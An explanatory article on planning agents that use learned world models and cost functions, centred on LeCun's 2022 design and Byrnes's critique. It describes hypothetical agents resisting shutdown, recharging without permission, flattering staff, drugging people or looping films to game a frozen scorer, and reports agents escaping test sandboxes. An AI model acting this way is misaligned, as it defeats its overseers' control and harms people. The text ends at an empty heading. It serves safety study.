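# How planning agents with learned world models and cost functions can pursue unintended goals

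## How an agent plans with a world model and a cost function

A planning agent is an AI system that chooses its actions by predicting their results. It has a world model, a learned function that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. It also has a cost function, which assigns each state a number, low for good states and high for bad ones. Before acting, the agent runs many candidate plans through the world model, adds up the costs of the predicted states, and carries out the plan with the lowest total. Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s, mostly using equations they wrote by hand. Neural networks can now learn the model from video and robot recordings, so agents can plan in settings for which nobody has equations.

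The best-known design for a general agent of this kind comes from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 while he was a chief scientist at Meta. The paper proposes a way to combine ideas that other people had almost all published before, and LeCun doesn't claim to have been the first to have them. He has since co-founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to build such systems. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes an interview in which he calls them controllable "by construction". Whether they are controllable depends a good deal on what happens when one of the parts is wrong.

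### The modules

A planning agent might control a warehouse trolley that has to keep its own battery charged. Its perception module is an encoder, a network that compresses readings from cameras and other sensors into a vector of numbers called the latent state. From this vector, the world model fills in what the sensors miss, such as a shelf behind the trolley, and predicts how the world will change, either on its own or in response to the trolley's actions.

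The world model's predictions deliberately leave out most detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary published four months before the paper, gives the example of a driver who has to anticipate nearby cars but can ignore the individual leaves on the trees. Some of the remaining details are still uncertain, such as whether a car at a fork will go left or right. LeCun therefore gives the world model an extra, unobserved input, and each value of that input yields a different plausible future.

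The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and training cannot change it. It measures the agent's immediate "discomfort", which for a robot could come from excessive force on its body, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun also suggests terms that make a legged robot stand up, favour new situations, or make human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant. He wants the intrinsic cost fixed to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost. It is the value function of reinforcement learning with the sign reversed, because reinforcement learning maximises reward and LeCun's agent minimises cost.

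An actor module proposes sequences of actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states along with their intrinsic costs. Finally there is the configurator, which sets up all the other modules for the task at hand. Its influence on the cost is easiest to see in symbols. For a state $s$, LeCun writes

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), \qquad IC(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s), \qquad TC(s) = \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s),$$

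where the $IC_i$ are the separate hard-wired terms, the $TC_j$ are the separate parts of the critic, and the configurator chooses the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$. So the terms are immutable and their weights are not. A hard-wired aversion to heat has no effect on behaviour while its weight is zero.

### Reflex and search

The agent in this design can act in two ways. In Mode-1, the encoder produces a state, a policy network maps that state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost module, and the motors carry it out. In Mode-2, the agent searches for a good sequence of actions. The actor proposes a sequence, the world model predicts the states that would follow, the cost module scores them, and the actor revises the sequence until the total cost stops falling. LeCun compares the two modes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2".

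Search takes a lot of computation, and the agent can search on only one task at a time because it has only one world model. LeCun therefore has the agent compile its searches into reflexes. It runs Mode-2, records the actions the search chose, and trains the policy network to output the same actions from the same states. The trained policy can then act alone or supply a good first guess that shortens the next search. When it acts alone, it repeats any mistakes in the searches it learned from. A guardrail cost, a term meant to rule out unsafe plans whatever the task, also can't block a reflex at the moment of action, because Mode-1 doesn't compute the cost.

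### The planning problem

In Mode-2 the agent solves

$$\min_{a[0],\dots,a[T-1]} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( IC(s[t]) + TC(s[t]) \Big), \qquad s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t]),$$

where $a[t]$ is the action at step $t$, $\mathrm{Pred}$ is the world model, and $T$ is the number of steps that the agent looks ahead. This is the sum in LeCun's paper, with the critic's estimate added at every predicted state. A more common form in control and reinforcement learning uses the critic once, at the end:

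$$\min_{a[0],\dots,a[T-1]} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} IC(s[t]) + TC(s[T]).$$

This form is easier to interpret because the world model accounts for the next $T$ steps and the critic accounts for everything after them. If the critic is applied at every step, a later cost can be counted more than once, directly and again in the critic's forecasts from earlier states. That changes the balance between near and distant costs, but the result still depends on the same learned or hand-built functions, $\mathrm{Pred}$, $IC$ and $TC$.

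The critic has to come from experience. During planning, the intrinsic cost module writes triplets into the short-term memory, each made of a time $\tau$, the state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost $IC(s_\tau)$. In training, the critic retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost from $\delta$ steps later, and adjusts its parameters to shrink

$$\big\| IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \big\|^2 .$$

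If the battery was usually almost flat ten minutes after the trolley entered the east corridor, the critic learns to output a high number for that corridor. LeCun presents this as the simplest case and mentions richer targets, such as the expected sum of discounted future costs. A cost $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. The effective horizon, roughly how far ahead costs still matter, is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

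Some stored states come from perception and others from futures the world model imagined, so a critic can train on incorrect predictions. The stored costs also depend on what the agent did at the time. If the trolley always turned back halfway down the east corridor, its memory holds nothing about a charging dock at the far end.

### One round of planning, with numbers

In model predictive control (MPC), the agent repeats the search as it acts. It plans $T$ steps ahead, carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result, then discards the rest of the plan and searches again. It replans because prediction errors accumulate along a plan, and a new observation resets them.

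Inside the loop, something has to do the minimising. Every module in LeCun's design is differentiable, which means that the agent can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost, and can adjust all the actions downhill together. When the cost jumps abruptly from one plan to the next, this works badly, and he allows for other searches. A common choice is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1997 and which needs nothing except the ability to score a plan:

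1. Give each action in the plan a bell curve, with a mean and a spread.
2. Draw a batch of plans at random from the curves, run each one through the world model and add up its cost.
3. Keep the cheapest few.
4. Move the curves to the mean and spread of the plans kept, and go back to step 2 until the spread is small or time runs out.

Suppose the trolley starts at position 0 on a straight track, with its dock at 4 metres. A plan consists of two moves, each up to 3 metres forwards or backwards, and the world model adds each move to the current position. The intrinsic cost is the distance from the dock, and the critic returns twice the distance left at the end of the plan. CEM starts with a mean of 0 and a spread of 2 for each move, and draws six plans.

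| Moves (m) | Predicted positions | Intrinsic costs | Critic at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +1 | 2, 3 | 2 + 1 | 2 | 5 |
| +3, −1 | 3, 2 | 1 + 2 | 4 | 7 |
| +1, +1 | 1, 2 | 3 + 2 | 4 | 9 |
| −1, +2 | −1, 1 | 5 + 3 | 6 | 14 |
| −2, +1 | −2, −1 | 6 + 5 | 10 | 21 |
| 0, −2 | 0, −2 | 4 + 6 | 12 | 22 |

The two cheapest plans survive. Their first moves have a mean of 2.5 and a spread of 0.5, and their second moves a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A new batch from these narrower curves might include +3, +1, at a cost of 1, and +2.5, +1.5, at a cost of 1.5. If those two survive, the means become 2.75 and 1.25, a plan that the model predicts will end exactly at the dock. Suppose the search stops there. The trolley rolls forward 2.75 metres and drops the second move. If its wheels slip and it comes to rest at 2.2 metres, the next round starts from 2.2, and the slip has cost it a little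 time. (Replanning would have been no use if the first move had taken it off the edge of a loading ramp.)

Real searches are much larger. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner that begins with 25 to 800 action sequences at each of its levels, improves them over 30 to 90 rounds of gradient descent, and then carries out ten steps before planning again.

### Distance to a goal image

*WARP-JEPA* describes a planner whose cost function has no term for hunger or pain. It belongs to a family of planners that use a much simpler cost and are built on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which consists of an encoder and a predictor. Developers train the predictor to predict the latent state of the next observation from the latent state of the current one and an action. The predictor doesn't have to reproduce pixels, and its training needs no rewards.

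To set such an agent a task, someone hands it a picture of the finished job. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state $z_g$, and the cost of a plan is the distance between the predicted latent states and $z_g$. In the general form that Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, give, the agent solves

$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{H} \alpha_k \, \big\| \hat z_{t+k} - z_g \big\|_2^2 ,$$

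where $\hat z_{t+k}$ is the latent state predicted $k$ steps ahead, $H$ is the planning horizon, and the weights $\alpha_k$ determine how much each step counts. With latent states of only two numbers and a goal at (1, 0), a plan that should end at (0.8, 0.1) costs 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, and one that should end at (0.2, 0.5) costs 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89. The agent takes the plan that costs 0.05.

Implementations compute the cost slightly differently. *UniJEPA* (2026) weights every step equally. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) counts only the last step, and sums absolute differences where the others sum squared differences.

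This cost is attractive because nobody has to write down what matters about the task. However, the agent tries to reproduce everything the encoder kept from the goal picture, whether or not the designer wanted it. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent state full of fast-changing detail makes a poor cost when the goal is to reach a place but the picture also happens to show a particular pose.

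### Relatives in reinforcement learning

Three well-known systems share much of this design. Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns a latent world model and then trains a policy and a critic on futures imagined inside it. It doesn't search when it acts, so it resembles LeCun's Mode-1 with a world model used in training. DeepMind's MuZero, also from 2020, searches a tree of possible moves in games such as chess and Go. Its learned model predicts rewards, values and promising moves without having to predict what the board looks like. TD-MPC, which Nicklas Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the closest of the three to the planning formula with the critic at the end. It samples action sequences in latent space, much as CEM does, and adds a learned value for what happens beyond the planning horizon.

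All three systems learn from rewards that the environment supplies during training, and each trains a network to predict those rewards, whereas LeCun's intrinsic cost is a fixed function that a designer writes. Results from these systems therefore provide a lot of evidence about planning with an imperfect model or critic, but less about planning with a hand-written cost.

### What existed by late 2026

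The world model and the search have advanced the most. Zholus and colleagues, at Meta, trained a world model of 8 billion parameters on 23 sets of robot recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Using CEM and a single image of the goal, it plans how a real robot arm should grasp, lift, and pick and place objects. Planning at several levels of detail, which the 2022 paper also proposed, now works too, at least in simulation. In the planner of Zhang and colleagues, the top level makes a coarse plan towards the goal, the first predicted state in that plan becomes the target for the level below, and the lowest level outputs motor commands. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%, but adding a fourth lowered it to 63%. On a block-pushing task, even the third level made the planner perform worse, probably because the short recordings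 provided too little training data.

Other parts of this kind of agent have been partly built. Wang and colleagues update the world model while the agent is working by comparing each prediction with the observation that follows. *WARP-JEPA* replaces the repeated search with a single pass of a network that proposes several plans, and the agent picks the best one. This comes close to training a network to choose actions directly, without search.

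The cost side is much less developed. The planners built by Zhang and colleagues, Zholus and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues minimise only latent distances. Their planning objectives contain no intrinsic cost in LeCun's sense, no critic and no guardrail cost, and a person does the configurator's job by choosing the goal image. The *RoboJEPA* model also departs from the 2022 design by predicting one future for each plan instead of several. Meta AI said at the start that it had not worked out exactly how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, or how to use the short-term memory. Critics have a long record in reinforcement learning, but the configurator has no comparable record. Experiments on these planners can therefore show what happens when predictions or latent distances mislead a search, but they cannot yet test the complete design.

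AMI Labs describes itself as a research lab that "is developing" world models, with which agents will plan "subject to safety guardrails". Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has said that it is not the usual startup that ships a product within three months, and i-SCOOP's *AMI Labs is betting on world models* adds that commercial applications may take years. The company does have a partner in healthcare, the firm Nabla. In October 2026 its news still consisted of papers and hires: French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) called the hierarchical planner "research rather than a product". (The same article credits *RoboJEPA* to AMI Labs, but the paper gives Meta as its home.)

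### Three faults and two outcomes

Each of the three functions in the planning formula can be wrong, and each has its own standard of what wrong means.

A **wrong prediction** is a mismatch between $\mathrm{Pred}$ and what the world does. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a planner that optimises the wrong objective, and note that small errors at each step compound over the horizon. The search makes this worse because it compares hundreds or thousands of plans and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost, which may be low because the plan is good or because the model errs in its favour. If the trolley's model was trained only on dry floors, a short cut over a wet ramp may have the lowest predicted cost because of such an error. This is usually called model exploitation, and a plan that the model predicts will reach the goal, but that fails when the agent carries it out, is called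 an adversarial plan.

A **wrong cost**, or cost misspecification, is a mismatch between the cost function and what its designers wanted. Better prediction does not fix it. Suppose the trolley's intrinsic cost measures only how empty its battery is, and every socket is in use. An accurate world model will predict that unplugging a forklift frees a socket where the trolley can charge, so that plan gets a low cost. Cost misspecification also includes bad weights from the configurator and a latent distance that ignores something people care about.

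A **wrong critic** is one where $TC$ doesn't match the intrinsic cost that follows. Suppose every dock in the trolley's first warehouse had a green lamp above it. The critic may learn to output low numbers near green lamps. In a second warehouse, where the exit signs are green, the trolley finds an efficient route to an exit and parks there with its battery running down. The distinction between a wrong critic and a wrong cost is not perfectly sharp, because LeCun also lets parts of the critic learn an objective from human demonstrations or serve subgoals that the configurator picks. Those parts aren't meant to predict future intrinsic cost, so an error in them behaves more like a wrong cost.

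The agent can detect a wrong prediction from its world model by comparing it with the next observation. An error in the critic takes longer to detect. If the critic underestimates the future battery cost of states near exit signs, the trolley's memory fills with pairs of those states and the high battery costs that followed some minutes later, and retraining on these pairs raises the estimate. The agent can't detect a wrong cost function from its own records because it has no other measure of success to compare it with, so someone outside the system has to notice the problem with the forklift.

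An observer sees one of two outcomes. The plan may fail, in which case the trolley slides off the ramp and never reaches the low-cost states that the search predicted. Or the plan may work but achieve something nobody intended, with the trolley charging at the forklift's socket, which was free as predicted. A failed plan can still hurt someone, but a competent one is also not stopped by obstacles, because an agent that replans after every step will look for a way round a blocked aisle.

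Wrong predictions mostly make the agent fail, while a wrong cost function mostly makes it pursue the wrong goal competently. A wrong critic can cause either problem, by leading the agent into a dead end or by sending it reliably to a wrong target such as the exit sign. Zholus and colleagues found that planning succeeded more often with larger world models. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often let the object drop. Using more computing power to run a larger world model therefore removes failures caused by poor prediction, but it doesn't correct a wrong cost function, which the agent then pursues more capably.

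A world model can be right about some things and wrong about others. It may predict the route to the dock correctly but omit a box on the floor, so the trolley arrives as planned and crushes the box. A guardrail cost against crushing things would not have helped, because the predicted state it scored had no box in it. A weak search can also miss a good plan even when all three functions are correct. Where a simulator is available, researchers can often tell the causes apart by replacing the world model with it and searching again. If the problem disappears, the world model's predictions were at fault. If the agent still ends up somewhere unwanted, and the score for getting there is low, the fault is in the cost or the critic. Running the simulator past the horizon then shows whether the critic's forecast was correct.

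## The dispute over a hard-wired cost

LeCun expects his agent to be safe because its cost function takes part in every search for a plan. If one term of that function is high whenever the warehouse trolley is about to hit someone, every plan that hits someone gets a high total cost, even in an unfamiliar aisle, and the search discards it. Developers, by contrast, make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of good and bad answers. This makes refusals more likely, but nobody can be sure what the chatbot will do with a request unlike any of the examples.

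LeCun's most detailed critic is Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that works on the same principles as the brain. Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about the architecture, including the world model, the critic and the fixed source of cost. But while LeCun thinks engineers can write terms for the cost module that keep the agent under control, Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write them, and that several terms in LeCun's paper would make the agent harder to control.

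### LeCun's case for control by design

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) set out to describe systems that can learn, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". A bolder version of this position appears in a reply to Yoshua Bengio, who wants advanced AI to be more like a predictive model than an agent with goals. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces the reply without naming its writer, who is evidently LeCun, since he presents "objective-driven AI" as his own term. He argues that a system without an objective can't do anything useful, and that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He says an AI system should instead be unable to do anything except fulfil the goals people give it, and that those goals must include guardrails.

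LeCun named some of the guardrails in a LinkedIn post of August 2025, in which he agreed with Hinton about what AI safety requires. TelecomLive's *Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun agrees with 'Godfather of AI'* (2025) reports that the two main ones are submission to humans and empathy. LeCun also wanted many simpler rules, such as not running people over. A programmer can approximate this rule with the predicted distance between the trolley and the nearest person, but has no comparable formula for empathy.

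LeCun also doubts that a machine would resist control. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. He thinks intelligence alone doesn't produce that impulse. Harrison Dupré, in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, quotes him as saying that most people have no problem leading groups of people smarter than themselves. In a debate with the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, recorded in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, he wrote that systems that wanted to take over "would have to be specifically designed to do so" and that designers will obviously do the opposite.

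The rest of his case is an analogy with aviation. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a session in which he said that careful engineering and regulation would make AI safe, as they had made aeroplanes safe. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he made the stronger claim that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people.

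By then several AI companies had reported agents that broke out of their test environments, and one of OpenAI's had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about these incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain them. He made a similar point in Seoul, saying that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to a Chinese report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). The agents ran on language models, so the incidents are not evidence against his own design. But if an agent causes harm while doing exactly what people asked, its instructions were incomplete, and a planner follows its cost function at least as literally.

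LeCun's argument does establish a link between cost and action, which fine-tuning does not offer. The agent will avoid a harmful plan if it searches instead of acting by reflex, if its world model predicts the harm, and if the guardrail term responds to that harm strongly enough to outweigh whatever the plan gains. Byrnes's objection concerns an earlier step, which is what the cost terms measure.

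### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes all the specific details in the 2022 paper about the intrinsic cost, which take up a few paragraphs. He begins with three of the suggested terms, which LeCun compares to hunger, pain and curiosity.

A hunger cost could be based on the agent's battery level. If the agent's world model can predict that the staff might one day decline to recharge it, plans that prevent this have a lower total cost than plans that don't. The agent might flatter the staff or, more effectively, arrange to recharge without anyone's permission. A pain cost creates the same incentive when people might damage the agent or fail to protect it, as does a curiosity cost when people might stop providing new things to explore.

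The agent avoids being switched off even without a survival instinct, because most of the futures in which it is off score badly. It avoids a blocked aisle for the same reason. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". AI researchers call the general pattern **instrumental convergence**, meaning that the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal, help with a wide range of final goals. Hinton makes the same point in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody intends harm. LeCun and Hinton agreed in 2025 about building in safety, but they still disagree about where the danger comes from.

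LeCun had already answered Russell's argument in a public debate on Facebook in 2019. He said it would matter only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them bad objectives with no safeguards. That is a fair reply to the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, but it makes safety depend entirely on the safeguards.

Byrnes doubts that the obvious fix, deleting the three terms, would work. An agent may need curiosity to learn a good world model, and the problem also arises from goals that people would want to keep, such as designing a better solar cell. Another suggestion is to treat the agent well, since people also feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be lovely colleagues. Byrnes replies that most people also have motives such as kindness and respect for norms, and that someone without these motives may stop cooperating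 once it no longer benefits them.

The argument applies most to agents that plan far ahead and can predict people's decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of one second, a cost five minutes away counts about 5% as much as an immediate one, so a trolley with that horizon gains almost nothing from winning the staff's favor. The trolley would also need a world model that predicts both people's decisions and the movement of boxes. The planners of 2026 have neither a long horizon nor a hunger term, so Byrnes's argument concerns the agents LeCun hopes to build, which would plan over long periods and understand the people around them.

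### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, and they define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\, V^*_R(s) - R(s) \,\big].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward that an agent could collect starting from $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula leaves out the reward for $s$ because the agent is already there, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. A state has high power if an agent could do well from it under many reward functions.

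A small example shows why such agents tend to avoid being switched off. Suppose the trolley can end up either switched off or parked at dock A, B or C. It can let a worker switch it off now, or drive away and then choose a dock. Its cost function depends only on which of these four outcomes occurs, and assigns them the costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, six give the lowest cost to being switched off and 18 give it to one of the docks. An agent that minimises its cost therefore drives away under three quarters of the cost functions. With 99 docks, it would do so under 99% of them.

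Turner and colleagues proved a general version for environments with a particular kind of symmetry. Roughly, if the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, plus others, then the first action, which keeps more futures open, is better under most reward functions. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have this symmetry.

But engineers don't choose reward functions at random, and LeCun's engineer can deliberately pick one of the six orders that put being switched off first. The theorem shows that such functions are a minority, but it doesn't show that they are hard to find. The basic theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly and acts optimally. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimality and showed that the tendency also appears in suboptimal decision-makers if changing a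 few parameters can redirect them towards many different goals. LeCun's planner fits that description well, since the same search will minimise whatever cost it receives.

Turner has since cautioned against using the 2021 theorem to predict how trained systems will behave, because training doesn't generally produce optimal policies. This caution applies less to an agent that minimises an explicitly written cost each time it acts, though it applies somewhat more if a learned critic supplies most of the score.

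The theorem also depends on rewards that attach to states. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that if a cost can depend on everything that happens along the way, any behaviour can be optimal. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, uses this to sketch an agent that accepts correction. The agent scores each plan on how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. The second score covers the whole course of the plan, so the agent can't score well by taking control now and handing it back later. This design is very close to a task cost with a guardrail, so Byrnes is not opposed to the form of LeCun's proposal, but a function that recognises when humans are in control is missing.

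### The Prosociality Score Model

The social terms in the 2022 paper might do this work. Besides human company and human pain, they cover praise and the sight of joy in nearby people, but LeCun gives no procedure for calculating any of them. Byrnes therefore invents one, and invites LeCun to correct him if he had something else in mind:

1. Let a robot with a camera and microphone move about, and record what it sees and hears.
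2. Pay people to rate each video frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain.
3. Combine the five ratings into one score, with a negative weight on pain.
4. Train a neural network to predict the score for any frame.
5. Freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

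He calls the network the Prosociality Score Model. His first objection holds even if the network scores everything correctly. Suppose the agent straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin and morphine drips until, delirious, they praise it for leaving the drips on. Interaction, joy, company and praise all score 10, and pain scores 0. Weighting the scores equally, subtracting pain from the rest and reversing the sign gives a cost of −40. An ordinary shift in the warehouse might score 5 for interaction, 4 for joy, 6 for company, 1 for praise and 1 for pain, which gives a cost of −15. The agent therefore gets a lower cost from drugging people than from an ordinary shift.

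Byrnes doesn't conclude that the agent would start buying heroin. The agent would choose that plan only if its critic predicted a low cost, and a critic with no experience of drugged crowds may not. Most people who have never taken heroin don't go looking for it, although their brains would reward them for taking it. What the agent would pursue therefore depends on how two learned functions respond to situations unlike their training data.

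One of them is the frozen scorer, which is trained on frames of a clumsy robot among ordinary people but later has to rate whatever a capable agent can bring about. In Byrnes's example, the agent notices that films of happy people lower its cost, so it starts editing its own. It finds that certain textures produce extraordinarily good scores and plays them in a loop. Image classifiers have the same weakness, since searching for the picture that maximises a classifier's output usually produces something bizarre. Although the looping film looks harmless, the agent may resist anyone who tries to turn it off, because that would raise its cost.

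The other is the critic, which learned from past costs and has to judge plans that nobody has tried. If the agent can invent new technology, its search covers plans that would change the world more than anything in its records. If the critic wrongly predicts a very low cost for one of these plans, the search will tend to find it.

In both cases the search makes the error worse. If a scorer is badly wrong about one plan in 100,000, testers who check a thousand random plans have a 99% chance of finding no errors. A search that scores a million plans of the same kind will encounter about ten errors, and any plans the scorer badly overrates will go to the top of the list. Byrnes calls the problem adversarial for this reason, with the agent itself as the adversary.

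Retraining can correct the critic after a bad plan, although that comes too late if the plan was irreversible. Any mistakes in the intrinsic cost remain, because LeCun made it immutable to stop it from drifting.

### Scoring latent states instead of pixels

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that he had misidentified the input to the intrinsic cost. In LeCun's paper, that input is the state produced by the perception module or the world model, not raw video. The correction is right, and it helps somewhat. A good latent state might represent a person and a film of a person quite differently, and then a trick with textures would no longer work on the intrinsic cost.

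Byrnes accepts that the scorer's problem might shrink, but the critic's would remain and labelling would become harder. A latent state encodes both what the camera saw and how the agent is conceptualising the scene. Suppose someone in the scene feels physically well but is mentally distressed. The rater would want a low cost when the latent state represents the person's physical wellbeing and a high cost when it represents their distress, but sees only a long list of numbers.

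The latent states also change as the encoder keeps learning, and a frozen scorer can't adapt. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, and the scorer reads the first, which rises with human pain. A scene with an injured worker produces (0.9, 0.1). After more training, the encoder might swap the two numbers and predict the world just as well. The same scene would then produce (0.1, 0.9), and the scorer's output would indicate almost no pain, even though the code for the intrinsic cost hadn't changed. Designers can freeze the encoder as well, which limits what the agent can learn, or they can keep retraining the scorer, which means it is no longer immutable. The problem would be worse if updates during operation, like those of Wang and colleagues, also changed the encoder.

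Roman Leventov, another commenter, thinks this difficulty is manageable. He treats immutability as a matter of degree, since even a "fixed" module changes whenever engineers release a new version. He proposes that the intrinsic cost learn very slowly, under human supervision, and that the world model learn slowly enough for the cost, the critic and people's understanding of the system to keep pace. He suggests that the more abstract levels of the world model might have to stay nearly constant over any five-year period. That would address the moving representation, but it would greatly restrict the agent's ability to learn about the world by itself, which is its main attraction.

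Other commenters proposed better ways to train the scorer. Developers could first train a network to predict text and video, then fit a simple classifier to its internal representations using a modest number of labelled examples of human feelings. Byrnes regards this as standard good practice. This method would improve the scorer on ordinary scenes, but the scorer would still be a learned function that the search could exploit.

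A more direct remedy is to penalize plans that look unfamiliar, which would keep the search in the region where the scorer and the critic are reliable. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but predicts in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) that a strong penalty would also rule out original ideas, and that disappointed developers would keep weakening it until the problem returned. How much the loss of original ideas matters depends heavily on the job. A warehouse trolley doesn't need to be inventive, and AMI Labs lists industrial process control among its intended applications, where operators would probably be glad of an agent that sticks to familiar plans. The loss would be a serious drawback for an agent that is supposed to do original science.

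### Modules that people can inspect

Another possible advantage of the design is that it separates prediction from evaluation. In a language model, knowledge about the world and tendencies to act share the same billions of parameters. According to notes posted with LeCun's paper on the forum LessWrong, a separate hard-wired cost module would be a large step forward for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. An engineer would at least know where to look for the agent's objective. The agent also makes an explicit plan before it acts, so a person or program could in principle read the predicted states and veto the plan.

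The same notes raise the problem of specifying the costs. The cost module needs concepts such as "person" or "injury", so developers would have to train the world model first and understand it well enough to find those concepts in it. On this view, developers must be able to interpret the world model before a hard-wired cost can provide any interpretability.

Byrnes values the separation too, because it lets engineers know where the critic is in memory and how training updates it, even if its contents are a mess of a trillion numbers. One commenter warned against trusting the modules' labels, since a critic may contain its own partial model of the world, knowledge about values may leak into the world model, and the actor may learn to minimise something other than the critic's output. Byrnes expects that engineers could deal with the more exotic versions of these problems. He worries most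 that every module will work as labelled and the planner will competently find a plan that the cost function rates highly but people would hate.

Leventov would build on the separation. He proposes extra networks that translate the world model's states into readable text, although he admits he doesn't know how to start training them alongside the critic. He would also add a module he calls an altruism controller. In 2023 he developed these ideas in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, whose title refers to the hierarchical version of the architecture. In a longer follow-up article, the agent trains on the outputs of a language model that serves as an "exemplary actor".

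If the translators stay outside the cost function, they would have one advantage over the Prosociality Score Model, because the search wouldn't favor plans that fool them. That protection weakens if the agent searches again after each veto, because any plan it carries out will be one that got past them. The exemplary actor is harder to reconcile with LeCun's intentions. It takes the agent's standard of good conduct from a language model, and LeCun regards language models as intrinsically unsafe because they imitate people. Leventov argues that an agent with this architecture could be aligned, but only with parts that the 2022 paper doesn't contain.

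### The configurator's weights

LeCun's paper protects the intrinsic cost from learning and "external modifications", but it lets the configurator reweight its terms "to drive different behavior at different times".

Suppose the trolley can take a long way round, with a battery cost of 6, or squeeze past a worker, with a battery cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 1. If the configurator gives the guardrail a weight of 10, the long way totals 6 and squeezing past totals 12, so the trolley goes round. With a weight of 3, squeezing past totals only 5, so the trolley does that instead. The guardrail works only if its weight is above 4. When the battery is nearly empty and the long way round costs 30, the weight has to be above 28, so a weight of 10 no longer protects the worker.

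Low guardrail weights could arise without any malfunction. If developers train the configurator to make tasks succeed, it will encounter many cases in which a weaker guardrail makes success more likely, and training will reinforce the weaker setting. The configurator also prepares the perception module for each task. If it tunes perception to shelves and floor markings and drops people from the latent state, even a guardrail with a very large weight can't respond to them.

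Designers could prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail weights. They could also make the guardrail a hard constraint instead of adding it to the other costs, so that the search rejects every plan whose guardrail cost exceeds some limit before it compares the rest. LeCun's recent descriptions suggest this second approach. His reply to Bengio refers to "safety guardrail constraints", whereas the formula in the 2022 paper is a weighted sum. A hard constraint removes the trade-off with battery power, but it still relies on the world model to predict the harm and on the guardrail to recognise it. Researchers have begun to test how well planners keep to such limits.

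### Byrnes's later work and LeCun's response

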